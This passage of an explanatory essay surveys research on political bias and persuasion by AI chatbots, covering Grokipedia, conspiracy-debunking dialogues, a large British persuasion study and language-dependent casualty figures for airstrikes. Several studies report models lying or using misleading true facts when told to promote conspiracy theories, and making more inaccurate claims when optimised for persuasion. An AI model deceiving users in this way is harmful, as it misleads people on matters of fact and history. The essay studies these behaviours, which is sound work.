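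Research on Grokipedia has the same difficulty. xAI's model writes this encyclopaedia, and xAI promotes it as less biased than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in both encyclopaedias in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia biography read as if a more conservative author had written it.

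Posztos attributes the difference to the politicians' own ideology. In both encyclopaedias, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, but this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia therefore moves the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left and the most conservative ones' to the right. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia widens the ideological spread without favouring a party. This may be slightly too generous, because if about half of Democrats' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, the two encyclopaedias agree at a point among the Democrats, not between the parties. A centrist politician's biography would then probably read as more conservative on Grokipedia too.

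These results alone can't show whether Grokipedia exaggerates or Wikipedia makes politicians sound more alike than they are, and a reader's answer is likely to depend on which encyclopaedia they trust. To find out, someone would have to check the biographies against the politicians' records and see which facts each encyclopaedia leaves out.

The two kinds of source are also becoming harder to separate. In *Inside AI's election news diet* (2026), Miyazaki and Thompson traced what five AI models read and cited when voters asked about the 2026 US Senate races, and found that Claude relied on Wikipedia. A chatbot could easily do the same for a history question. Its answer would then partly be a rewritten Wikipedia article, and comparing it with Wikipedia would mostly measure the effect of the rewriting. The influence may soon run in the other direction too, since chatbots can retrieve pages that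 other AI models wrote, including Grokipedia's.

Wikipedia's public record of changes is an advantage even if its articles are not neutral. In Yale University's announcement, Karell contrasts this openness with the opaque way companies develop chatbots. Few readers look at an article's history, but journalists and historians can, and they can correct what they find. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace why GPT-4o used a particular adjective or edit the wording for other readers. Companies can also replace a model overnight, so the text a critic objected to may no longer exist a month later.

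### Do newer models still lean?

Newer models may well behave differently from GPT-4o, which is more than two years old. Companies have released many models since then, and politicians have pressed those companies on this subject. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered that AI models used by the federal government must not sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

The available tests suggest that most chatbots had not changed much, at least at first. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave political quizzes to five mainstream chatbots and two openly political ones. According to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the shift in Washington politics. In February and March 2026, Danish political scientists and computer scientists asked several leading models, including ones from the ChatGPT,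 Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, to take positions on statements from Danish voting-advice tests. They placed the answers on two scales, one for economic policy and one for freedom and authority. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political Perspectives* describes research in which most chatbots were more progressive than conservative, more globalist than nationalist and more in favour of regulation than against it. The article is a secondhand account, but the findings it reports are consistent with the Yale result and most earlier studies.

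These tests also need a neutral point to measure bias from, and they don't all use the same one. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and found that their values differed. A chatbot that matched the average American would probably still look left-wing in some countries and right-wing in others. A Danish voting test has a different centre. Public opinion is a poor standard for historical questions in any case, because a majority can be wrong about what happened in Seattle.

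A quiz is also an indirect way to study how a chatbot answers history questions. It forces a model to agree or disagree with statements such as "taxes on the rich should be higher", which a chatbot might decline to do in ordinary conversation. A model could choose left-wing answers on such a test and still write a balanced account of a strike, or refuse to take any position and write a slanted one. The Danish researchers tested what the models had learned in training, so a chatbot that searches the web might answer differently.

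The Grokipedia comparison is more relevant, since it uses texts that people read and includes data from November 2026. But it covers one company's product, and biographies of politicians are only partly history. None of this research repeats the Yale experiment with models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Most chatbots likely still leaned somewhat left of centre by American standards in early 2026. We don't know whether a history summary from the strongest models of December 2026 would change readers' opinions, or by how much.

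### Events that people already care about

Karell told PsyPost that the effect on opinion surprised him and probably appeared because the events were unfamiliar. He would have expected no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, because many people already have firm views on them.

If that is right, a chatbot's framing of 1948 would have little effect on an Israeli or Palestinian who grew up with the story, but it could have more on an American student who had never heard of Lydda. Many people who ask chatbots about a distant conflict are in the student's position. Their opinions can matter a great deal to the two sides, which is one reason Israel's government pays for websites aimed at chatbots. The student would probably also learn more, since people who already know the facts gain little from a clearer summary.

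The Yale effects may be as large for such readers, but their direction does not carry over. "Liberal" and "conservative" are positions in American politics, and the researchers measured opinions on strikes and school curricula. A model's lean on those subjects does not determine how it describes a war between two national movements that each have supporters on the left and the right. It might also favor one side on the refugees of 1948 and the other on the Arab states' invasion that May.

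## Conversations designed to change a belief

The Yale participants read fixed texts that were not tailored to their existing views on strikes. A chatbot can ask what someone believes and why, and then respond to those reasons. Researchers have tested whether such conversations can talk people out of false beliefs or win them over to a political position. One of the experiments included Holocaust denial, but none covered disputes like the one over 1948.

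### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory for three rounds (about eight minutes) or chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. In the first of the two main experiments, the argument lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did, or about a fifth of the starting level. Two months later, belief had not clearly risen again.

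That is a large effect for one conversation, but about 73% of the people who argued with the chatbot still rated their theory at or above the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 chatbot claims from sample conversations as true and the other as misleading. A few participants had named a theory that is true, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments under Project MK Ultra, and the chatbot did not clearly lower belief in those. This is weak evidence that it leaves true beliefs intact, because only 1.2% of participants named a true theory and the result for them is compatible with anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

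*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, applied the same method to much older beliefs. The researchers showed six antisemitic claims to 2,432 US adults in January 2025, and about half (1,224) rated at least one as more likely true than false. The least popular claim was that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated, but 267 people (11%) leaned towards agreeing with it.

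The researchers randomly divided the believers into three groups. One group argued with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the claim they had rated highest. Another talked with Claude about working from home. The third did the same, then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. If participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, this message should have changed their ratings about as much as the argument did.

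The argument lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the message. The pattern was the same for all six claims, but the result for the Holocaust claim is probably imprecise because at most 267 people, split across three groups, could have discussed it.

The participants' explanations suggest why a standard leaflet might do worse. Of the claims they made to support the idea that the Holocaust was exaggerated, 48% came from only one person each. A museum could not print an answer to every claim, but a chatbot can respond to whichever one a person raises.

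About half of the change was still visible a month later. Belief rose only slightly among people who had argued with Claude, from 67.4 to 70.3, but it fell in the control group without any argument, which narrowed the gap. The effect on prejudice was weaker. The argument did not change how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews. Among the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings by 7.3 points, but a simple comparison of the groups a month later no longer showed a clear difference. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study, according to Ynet's *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, which limits how far they could have picked favourable results.

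### Which part of the conversation does the work

These results could be due to the evidence, a friendly tone or the novelty of talking to a machine. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The effect survived when GPT-4 kept its explanations short, when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without any counterevidence. Each version had about 160 participants, so modest differences between versions could have gone undetected, but the results fit the view that evidence matters most.

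The method also doesn't seem to require any special trust in machines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that it also works when participants think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are talking to AI.

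It is less clear how much the back-and-forth adds. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and personally tailored messages about American political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) did find a benefit when it compared a conversation with Google's Gemini to a list of 15 facts and their sources. The experiment was run twice, in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and after another killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 472 and 1,042 participants who believed a conspiracy theory about the event. Arguing with Gemini lowered their belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than reading the list did. Some of this advantage may come from attention,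 since participants could skim the list but had to exchange at least five rounds of messages with Gemini.

The effect was about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half what the earlier experiments had found. Almost nothing about the gunman's motives was public after the Trump shooting, so Gemini used less evidence than chatbots had against older theories, and more often advised people to be cautious and rely on credible sources. A chatbot would face the same problem with a massacre that left few documents.

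In 34 conversations after the Kirk shooting, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Its training had probably ended before the killing. This error is serious in a bot meant to correct people, because the bot may label a true report as a rumour when the report is missing from its training text.

### Persuasion on political issues

Other researchers have used conversation to move people towards a chosen opinion, whether or not evidence could show it to be correct. The largest such study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute, which also ran the British search trial, was involved in the study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 British adults took part in one or more of three experiments, for a total of 76,977 participations. The experiments used 19 models, including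 GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made the models more persuasive. The table gives the estimated gain in points on the agreement scale.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
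| Ten times as much computing power in the model's first stage of training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.5 points came from OpenAI's later training. The researchers also had the model write at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, then picked the one it rated most likely to change the user's mind. This made Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as GPT-4o from August 2024. An advocacy group could therefore build a chatbot that persuasive without a leading company's model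 or permission.

Personal information about the user did little to make the chatbots more persuasive, despite widespread worry about targeted propaganda. Factual claims mattered more. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the chatbot to appeal to the user's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

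A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a nine-minute conversation moved it by about 9. The conversation's larger effect, which contrasts with what Argyle and colleagues found, could come from the dialogue itself or from having room for far more claims. The comparison does not separate these explanations. About 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Newer models may be even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

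### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also had software check 466,769 of the models' claims against the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But what made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive version.

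The most persuasive conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Their readers therefore saw about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about sixteen accurate claims instead of five, so it would be wrong to describe these conversations simply as misinformation.

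The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes one explanation for the inaccuracy, that anyone who needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones. A museum or teacher who wants an honest bot might therefore be able to leave out doubtful claims without making it much less persuasive. The result also gives propagandists little reason to check their bots' claims.

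Chatbots may also make more errors when arguing for one side of a dispute than for the other. In election experiments in several countries, chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those that promoted left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A history chatbot might also make more mistakes when arguing for the side with fewer written records.

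These were controlled conditions. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such long political conversations without being paid. Someone who asks an advocate's bot about 1948 has chosen the subject, but may not know that the bot has instructions to take a side.

### Why the British search trial found no such effect

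These results can be reconciled with the second British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people gained knowledge even from a version of GPT-4o that was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with a policy, such as a pay rise for public-sector workers, while Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people believed more true statements and fewer false ones. A chatbot can do well on both measures by changing someone's opinion with accurate facts.

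Persuasion can also leave a knowledge score unchanged. If a bot made people more likely to believe both true and false statements against immigration, their gains on the true statements could cancel out their losses on the false ones, even though their opinions had changed.

The tasks and instructions differed too. Participants in the British search trial researched a whole issue and could ask about any part of it, while the chatbots in the Science study argued for one position. The persuasive GPT-4o in the search trial was allowed to use only accurate information. Most of the models in the Science study had no comparable rule, and the instruction to give plenty of evidence made some of them less accurate.

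The two studies also used different comparison groups. The Science study's effect of about 10 points is the difference between having a persuasive conversation and having none, while the search trial compared chatbots that all informed people about the issue. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared one set of instructions with another, the best one added only 2.3 points, and a trial with 1,711 people could miss an effect of that size. Both sets of instructions also told the model to persuade, so the Science study cannot show how much a neutral chatbot would have changed people's opinions.

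### The same method used to mislead

There is a good case for correction bots because they answer a person's own reasons and have some effect even on people with strong beliefs. Few historians have time to argue with Holocaust deniers one at a time, but a school or museum could offer a bot to do it cheaply. Rabb and colleagues have already put one called DebunkBot online. Their main practical worry is that believers won't use it without the payment they would get in an experiment.

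The more serious objection is that the method may work just as well for false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

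| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third row, the models had permission to lie, and most did. When they argued for a theory, 41% of Claude's checked claims were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. But GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that resists such instructions, but most of the models tested in early 2026 did not. All four of the newer models now have successors, which may behave differently.

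Participants could not easily tell whether they had the misleading or the correcting version of GPT-4o, and they rated the two as about equally unbiased. They also thought the misleading version gave stronger arguments and more information that was new to them. Asking users whether a history bot seems fair would therefore be a poor way to check it.

More encouragingly, a second conversation, in which a chatbot corrected the false claims, brought belief below its starting level. People were also cautious about what they would say in public, and arguments for a theory changed the social media posts they would share much less than arguments against it did. However, the researchers corrected the claims immediately and admitted that the first chatbot had misled people, which a government that built a chatbot to deny a massacre would be unlikely to do.

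Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments more than halved its ability to promote conspiracy theories but barely affected its ability to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. In the other conversations, it still raised belief somewhat, mostly by choosing true facts that gave a misleading impression. A chatbot that denies a massacre could do the same by saying that estimates of the dead vary widely, that one witness later changed their story and that a famous photograph shows a different war. These statements could all be true and still leave a user doubting that the massacre happened.

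### False claims and disputes over blame

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers could say in advance which changes in belief would be improvements. For example, German documents, population records, physical remains and the testimony of survivors and perpetrators establish that the Holocaust happened, so someone who comes to doubt this evidence less has moved closer to the truth.

"Zionism is to blame for the Palestinian refugee problem" is a different kind of statement because it is partly a value judgment. A bot might lower someone's agreement with it from 80 to 65, about the size of the effects above, and a bot with the opposite instructions might raise agreement by the same amount. The makers of both could report a success, and historical records can't settle which of them is right. Many of the 707 issues in the Science study were also partly questions of values, and on those the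 researchers could measure only how far people's views moved, not whether people were better informed.

Real arguments often mix factual claims with moral judgements. Someone might say that Arab leaders ordered the Palestinians to leave and that Israel therefore owes the refugees nothing. The Israeli intelligence analysis of 1948 is strong evidence against such orders as a general explanation for why the Palestinians left. Whether Israel owes the refugees anything is a judgement about justice, and the speaker's conclusion would not follow automatically even if the factual claim were true. A good chatbot would correct the factual claim with evidence and then explain how people on each side argue about the obligation.

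Even an expert consensus may cover only part of a question. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 argue with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about a topic such as rent control. Agreement with the supposed misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Economists can study how rent control affects the housing supply, but whether protecting current tenants is worth the reduction in supply is a political choice. Californians voted on a version of that choice in Proposition 33.

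The same experiment suggests that correction would be harder in a bitter historical dispute. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%, and people who saw it argued back more. Supporters of both Israel and the Palestinians already hear from their own side that chatbots are biased against them.

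A bot with a fixed conclusion can also be wrong about the facts. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt so that the other two could intervene as peacemakers. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, denied in Parliament that he had known about the attack in advance, and proof of the agreement emerged only later. A bot instructed in 1957 to debunk rumours of a secret deal would have had official denials to quote and talked people out of a true belief.

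The instructions in the antisemitism experiment told Claude to persuade users that their theory "is not supported". Fixing the conclusion in advance is reasonable for Holocaust denial, but a bot that answers questions about many disputed events should first weigh the evidence for each claim. In *Just the facts*, GPT-4 still changed people's minds when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade them. A history bot could therefore probably keep much of the benefit without an instruction to persuade.

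## One airstrike, two languages: casualty figures from ChatGPT

A chatbot can give people different accounts of the same event because they ask in different languages, even when nobody has told it to persuade them. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in particular airstrikes. They used Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes on Palestinians, and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes on Kurds. In both conflicts, GPT-3.5 tended to report fewer deaths when asked in the attacker's language.

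### Fifty strikes in each conflict

For each conflict, the researchers randomly chose 50 strikes from the UCDP database, which records violent events around the world, mainly from international news reports. Each question gave the attacker, the date and the place, such as the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza on 21 August 2014. Because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, they asked each question 50 times per language, collecting 2,500 answers in each.

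GPT-3.5 also translated the questions and answers, and native speakers checked a sample. Every request started a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. As an ordinary assistant, GPT-3.5 gave too many vague answers, so the researchers told it to act as an expert in quantitative military history. This made the answers easier to compare, but ordinary users would probably have seen fewer exact numbers.

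Using two conflicts helped to rule out the explanation that GPT-3.5 simply reported more deaths in whichever language had more text to learn from. Arabic has about 380 million speakers and Hebrew about 9 million, while Turkish has several times as many as Kurmanji, the form of Kurdish in the test. If the amount of text explained the gap, the death toll would have been lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, but higher in Turkish than in Kurmanji. Instead, it was lower in the attacker's language both times, by 34% for Hebrew and 33% for Turkish on the researchers' measure.

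In the attacker's language, GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny the strike or describe a different event. The article puts these evasive answers at 50 in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and at 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. These figures are probably percentages, because Steinert and Kazenwadel calculate that treating the evasive answers as reports of zero deaths raises the gap between languages to more than 50%. Counts that small out of 2,500 would hardly change it.

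Some of the Turkish answers described 13 Turkish captives. Turkey says the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, executed them in a cave in 2021. Someone who asked how many people a Turkish strike had killed could therefore read about Turks killed by the other side.

### Is it 27% lower, 34% lower or 34% higher?

Accounts of this research give different headline figures. Kazenwadel and Steinert's preprint, *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (2023), reported death tolls 27% lower in the attacker's language, while the figure in the published article is 34% lower. In the University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, Steinert says instead that the Arabic figures were 34% higher.

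The published figure should replace the preprint's, which came from only ten strikes per conflict and ten repetitions. The two figures are compatible, since the article reports a gap between Hebrew and Arabic of 34 ± 11%, where 11 is one standard error, and the data therefore fit an average gap from about 12% to 56%. The pattern did not hold for every strike. In the preprint, ChatGPT gave higher death tolls in Arabic for eight of the ten Israeli strikes and in Kurdish for seven of the ten Turkish ones.

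"34% lower" and "34% higher" are different claims because each percentage is relative to a different number. If the Arabic answer is 100 deaths and the Hebrew answer is 66, the Hebrew figure is 34% lower, but the Arabic figure is 52% higher.

A note in the article shows that the researchers did neither calculation. For each strike, they divided the difference by the average of the two figures:

gap = (Arabic − Hebrew) / [(Arabic + Hebrew) / 2]

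They then averaged the gaps, using only strikes that had a death toll in both languages. This formula treats the two languages equally and limits the influence of extreme answers, but its result is not an ordinary percentage. The table shows what each version of "34%" would mean for a single strike.

| Meaning of "34%" | Hebrew answer | Arabic answer | Hebrew lower by | Arabic higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
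| Hebrew is 34% lower | 66 | 100 | 34% | 52% |
| Arabic is 34% higher | 100 | 134 | 25% | 34% |
| The article's formula | 83 | 117 | 29% | 41% |

For a strike with the average gap, the Hebrew figure was about 29% lower than the Arabic one or, equivalently, the Arabic figure was about 41% higher. Both popular versions, including the one in the article's abstract, are slightly wrong. The preprint does not give its formula. If it used an ordinary percentage, its 27% would be about 31% on the article's measure, and part of the apparent increase would come from the change of formula.

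The press release also introduces the result as a difference in civilian casualties, but the 34% covers everyone killed, including fighters.

### Civilians and children

In a separate test, the researchers asked more generally what had happened in each strike and counted the words in the answers. The Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, children being killed six times as often, and female victims three times as often. They mentioned the United Nations 13 times, while the Hebrew answers never did. The word "terrorist" appeared more than six times as often in the Hebrew answers as in the Arabic ones. Kurdish answers mentioned children being killed ten times as often as Turkish ones, and civilian casualties about 50% more often.

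These figures count mentions rather than victims, so they don't mean GPT-3.5 reported six times as many dead children in Arabic. The same ratios appear in the preprint, so they probably come from the original ten strikes per conflict. Still, they suggest a difference in framing that a correct death toll would not remove. For the same strike, a Hebrew speaker might read about an attack on Hamas and an Arabic speaker about an attack on families, and both descriptions could be true.

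### Why the language matters

The simplest explanation is that the model learned from different texts in each language. A question in Hebrew makes the model more likely to produce Hebrew phrases and the claims that usually appear with them. If Hebrew newspapers reported fewer Palestinian deaths than Arabic newspapers did, GPT-3.5 would have reproduced the difference.

Steinert and Kazenwadel tested part of this explanation by searching a news archive for Arabic reports from the day of each strike and the next three days. On average, the death tolls in these reports matched those in the UCDP database. GPT-3.5's figures were clearly higher in both languages, though its lower Hebrew figures were on average closer to the reported ones. Exaggeration by Arabic newspapers is therefore an unlikely cause of the gap, although the match is not fully independent evidence, since the newspapers and the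 database could rely on the same original reports.

The researchers instead blame GPT-3.5's poor recall of rare facts, such as the death toll of a small strike. The words "Israeli", "airstrike", "Gaza" and "killed" appear together far more often in articles about the deadliest attacks or a whole war, so the model may give the death toll from one of those. That figure is usually too high, because attacks that kill many people get more coverage. There may be less text about such attacks in the attacker's language, which leads to lower figures or a denial.

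Turkish press coverage fits this account. The archive had a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, and that report gave one death, while the database lists five. But the archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish newspapers, so the researchers could not compare the two sides' coverage in either conflict.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence that training a model on text in one language changes its answers in that language. Waight, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on additional news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. After as few as 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The articles also affected its answers in other languages, most of all in those with similar writing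 systems. A model therefore shares some knowledge across languages, which may be why GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic.

### Do newer models do this?

GPT-3.5's casualty figures are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced the model many times. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes per conflict and again found higher average death tolls in Arabic and Kurdish. GPT-4 denied strikes less often than GPT-3.5 but also gave fewer exact numbers. Ten strikes per conflict are too few to show whether the gap between languages had shrunk.

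Tests of more recent models have found language effects on other subjects. Solomon Messing, who worked on the Chinese media study, reran its main tests on models from 2026. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more answers in its main language favoured its government relative to answers in English (a correlation of −0.89). *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that language also affects answers about the war in Ukraine.

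Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test to contested history in *Same question, different history*. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. When they asked in Russian who invented the radio, 85% of the answers named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov, compared with about half in other languages. Guglielmo Marconi appeared in nearly every answer whatever the language. Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of that person appearing by about 80%.

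This is milder than what GPT-3.5 did with airstrikes. Only 4.6% of the answers named one inventor and no rivals, so most users would at least have learned that people dispute the credit. But someone who asked in English might not have learned that Popov was a candidate.

Omissions also appear in answers about current wars. The Anti-Defamation League's *Lost in Translation* compared English and Persian answers to questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran. According to Israel National News, the researchers collected 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the war. Persian answers from several models did not mention the war, while Gemini's English answers referred to it by name. The League is a campaign group, so its judgements about tone are debatable, but it is easy to check whether an answer mentions a war.

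None of these tests included a question about a death toll, so it is unknown whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would still report fewer deaths from the Nuseirat strike in Hebrew than in Arabic.

### Korean, Chinese and Japanese disputes

The company that trains a model may influence its answers as much as the user's language does. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate the two influences. They tested GPT-4 and four small open models: Bllossom from Korea, Qwen1.5 from China, Rakuten from Japan and Llama 3 from the United States. They asked the questions in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English.

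They began with 70 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is your country's name?" Most models usually answered for the country whose language the question was in. The Chinese model, for example, tended to answer as if it were Japanese when asked in Japanese.

The researchers then asked about four disputes. Two are over islands, Dokdo or Takeshima (Korea and Japan) and Senkaku or Diaoyu (China and Japan). The third is over whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. The fourth concerns the "comfort women", many of them Korean, whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. The model's origin mattered more in these disputes, at least for the Korean and Chinese models.

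The paper lists individual answers for those two models, and the side they favor doesn't consistently match the language of the question. In the three disputes involving Korea, Bllossom's answers sided with Korea in 7 of 12 cases in Korean, 8 of 12 in Chinese, 7 of 12 in Japanese and 9 of 12 in English. Qwen's answers sided with China in 5 of 8 cases in Chinese, 6 of 8 in Korean and none in English. None of Qwen's answers to the Korean version of the Goguryeo question sided with Korea. A chatbot therefore does not always give people their own country's version.

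These counts are small, and Kim and Kim collected only one answer to each question. Most questions also forced a choice, such as whether a statement was true or false. When the researchers asked open questions about a dispute, the model often took no side, and they classified such answers as "invalid", along with refusals and irrelevant replies. But a balanced answer may be the best one for a territorial dispute. The study is therefore better evidence of how small models answer when forced to choose than of what people usually read from chatbots.

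Language also seems to matter less where a historical fact is well established. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that answers in different languages agreed almost completely about the Holocaust in Romania. But answers in Hungarian often departed from the consensus on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War.

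### What searching the web might change

Retrieval should help with rare facts such as the Nuseirat death toll, but a search in the user's language may find only coverage from the side that speaks it. Someone who asks in Turkish about a Turkish strike might get no death toll, because the Turkish press rarely printed one. A search in English or Kurdish would be more likely to find one.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested this with 251 disputed territories. They asked several models which country each territory belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it, with and without passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o's answers in different languages agreed 79.9% of the time without passages and 77.2% with passages only in the language of the question. For GPT-4o mini, agreement fell from 78.6% to 71.7%. Retrieval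 in one language can therefore make answers less consistent, although agreement for Cohere's Command R rose from 64.2% to 74.3%. Passages in several languages raised its agreement further, to 78.7%.

The choice of sources matters as well as their language. Ram compared three major chatbots' answers about the Israel–Gaza conflict in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Lebanon and Israel, and in English from the United Kingdom. The answers differed in the facts they presented, whom they held responsible and which sources they used. The chatbots tended to rely heavily on official state institutions, even when those institutions were spreading contested or misleading claims. Ram calls the audit exploratory, so it shows that such differences occur but not how common they are.

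In a war, the official source is often one of the sides and has a reason to change the number of dead, so preferring official sources is riskier than it is for tax rates or train times. This preference could also distort answers about 1948, because after the war Israelis had a state with an army and archives and Palestinians did not. But official documents can also contradict a government's account, as the Israeli intelligence analysis of 1948 did. A chatbot would do better to consider who wrote a document, when and for whom than to trust or distrust all official sources.

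The user's location, as well as their language, may affect ChatGPT's answers. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* describes a test by Whitebox, a company that tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers. In the test, ChatGPT framed Israel differently for users in Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. Whitebox has a commercial interest in such differences, and language rather than location may explain some of them.

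### Newspapers and encyclopaedias differ too

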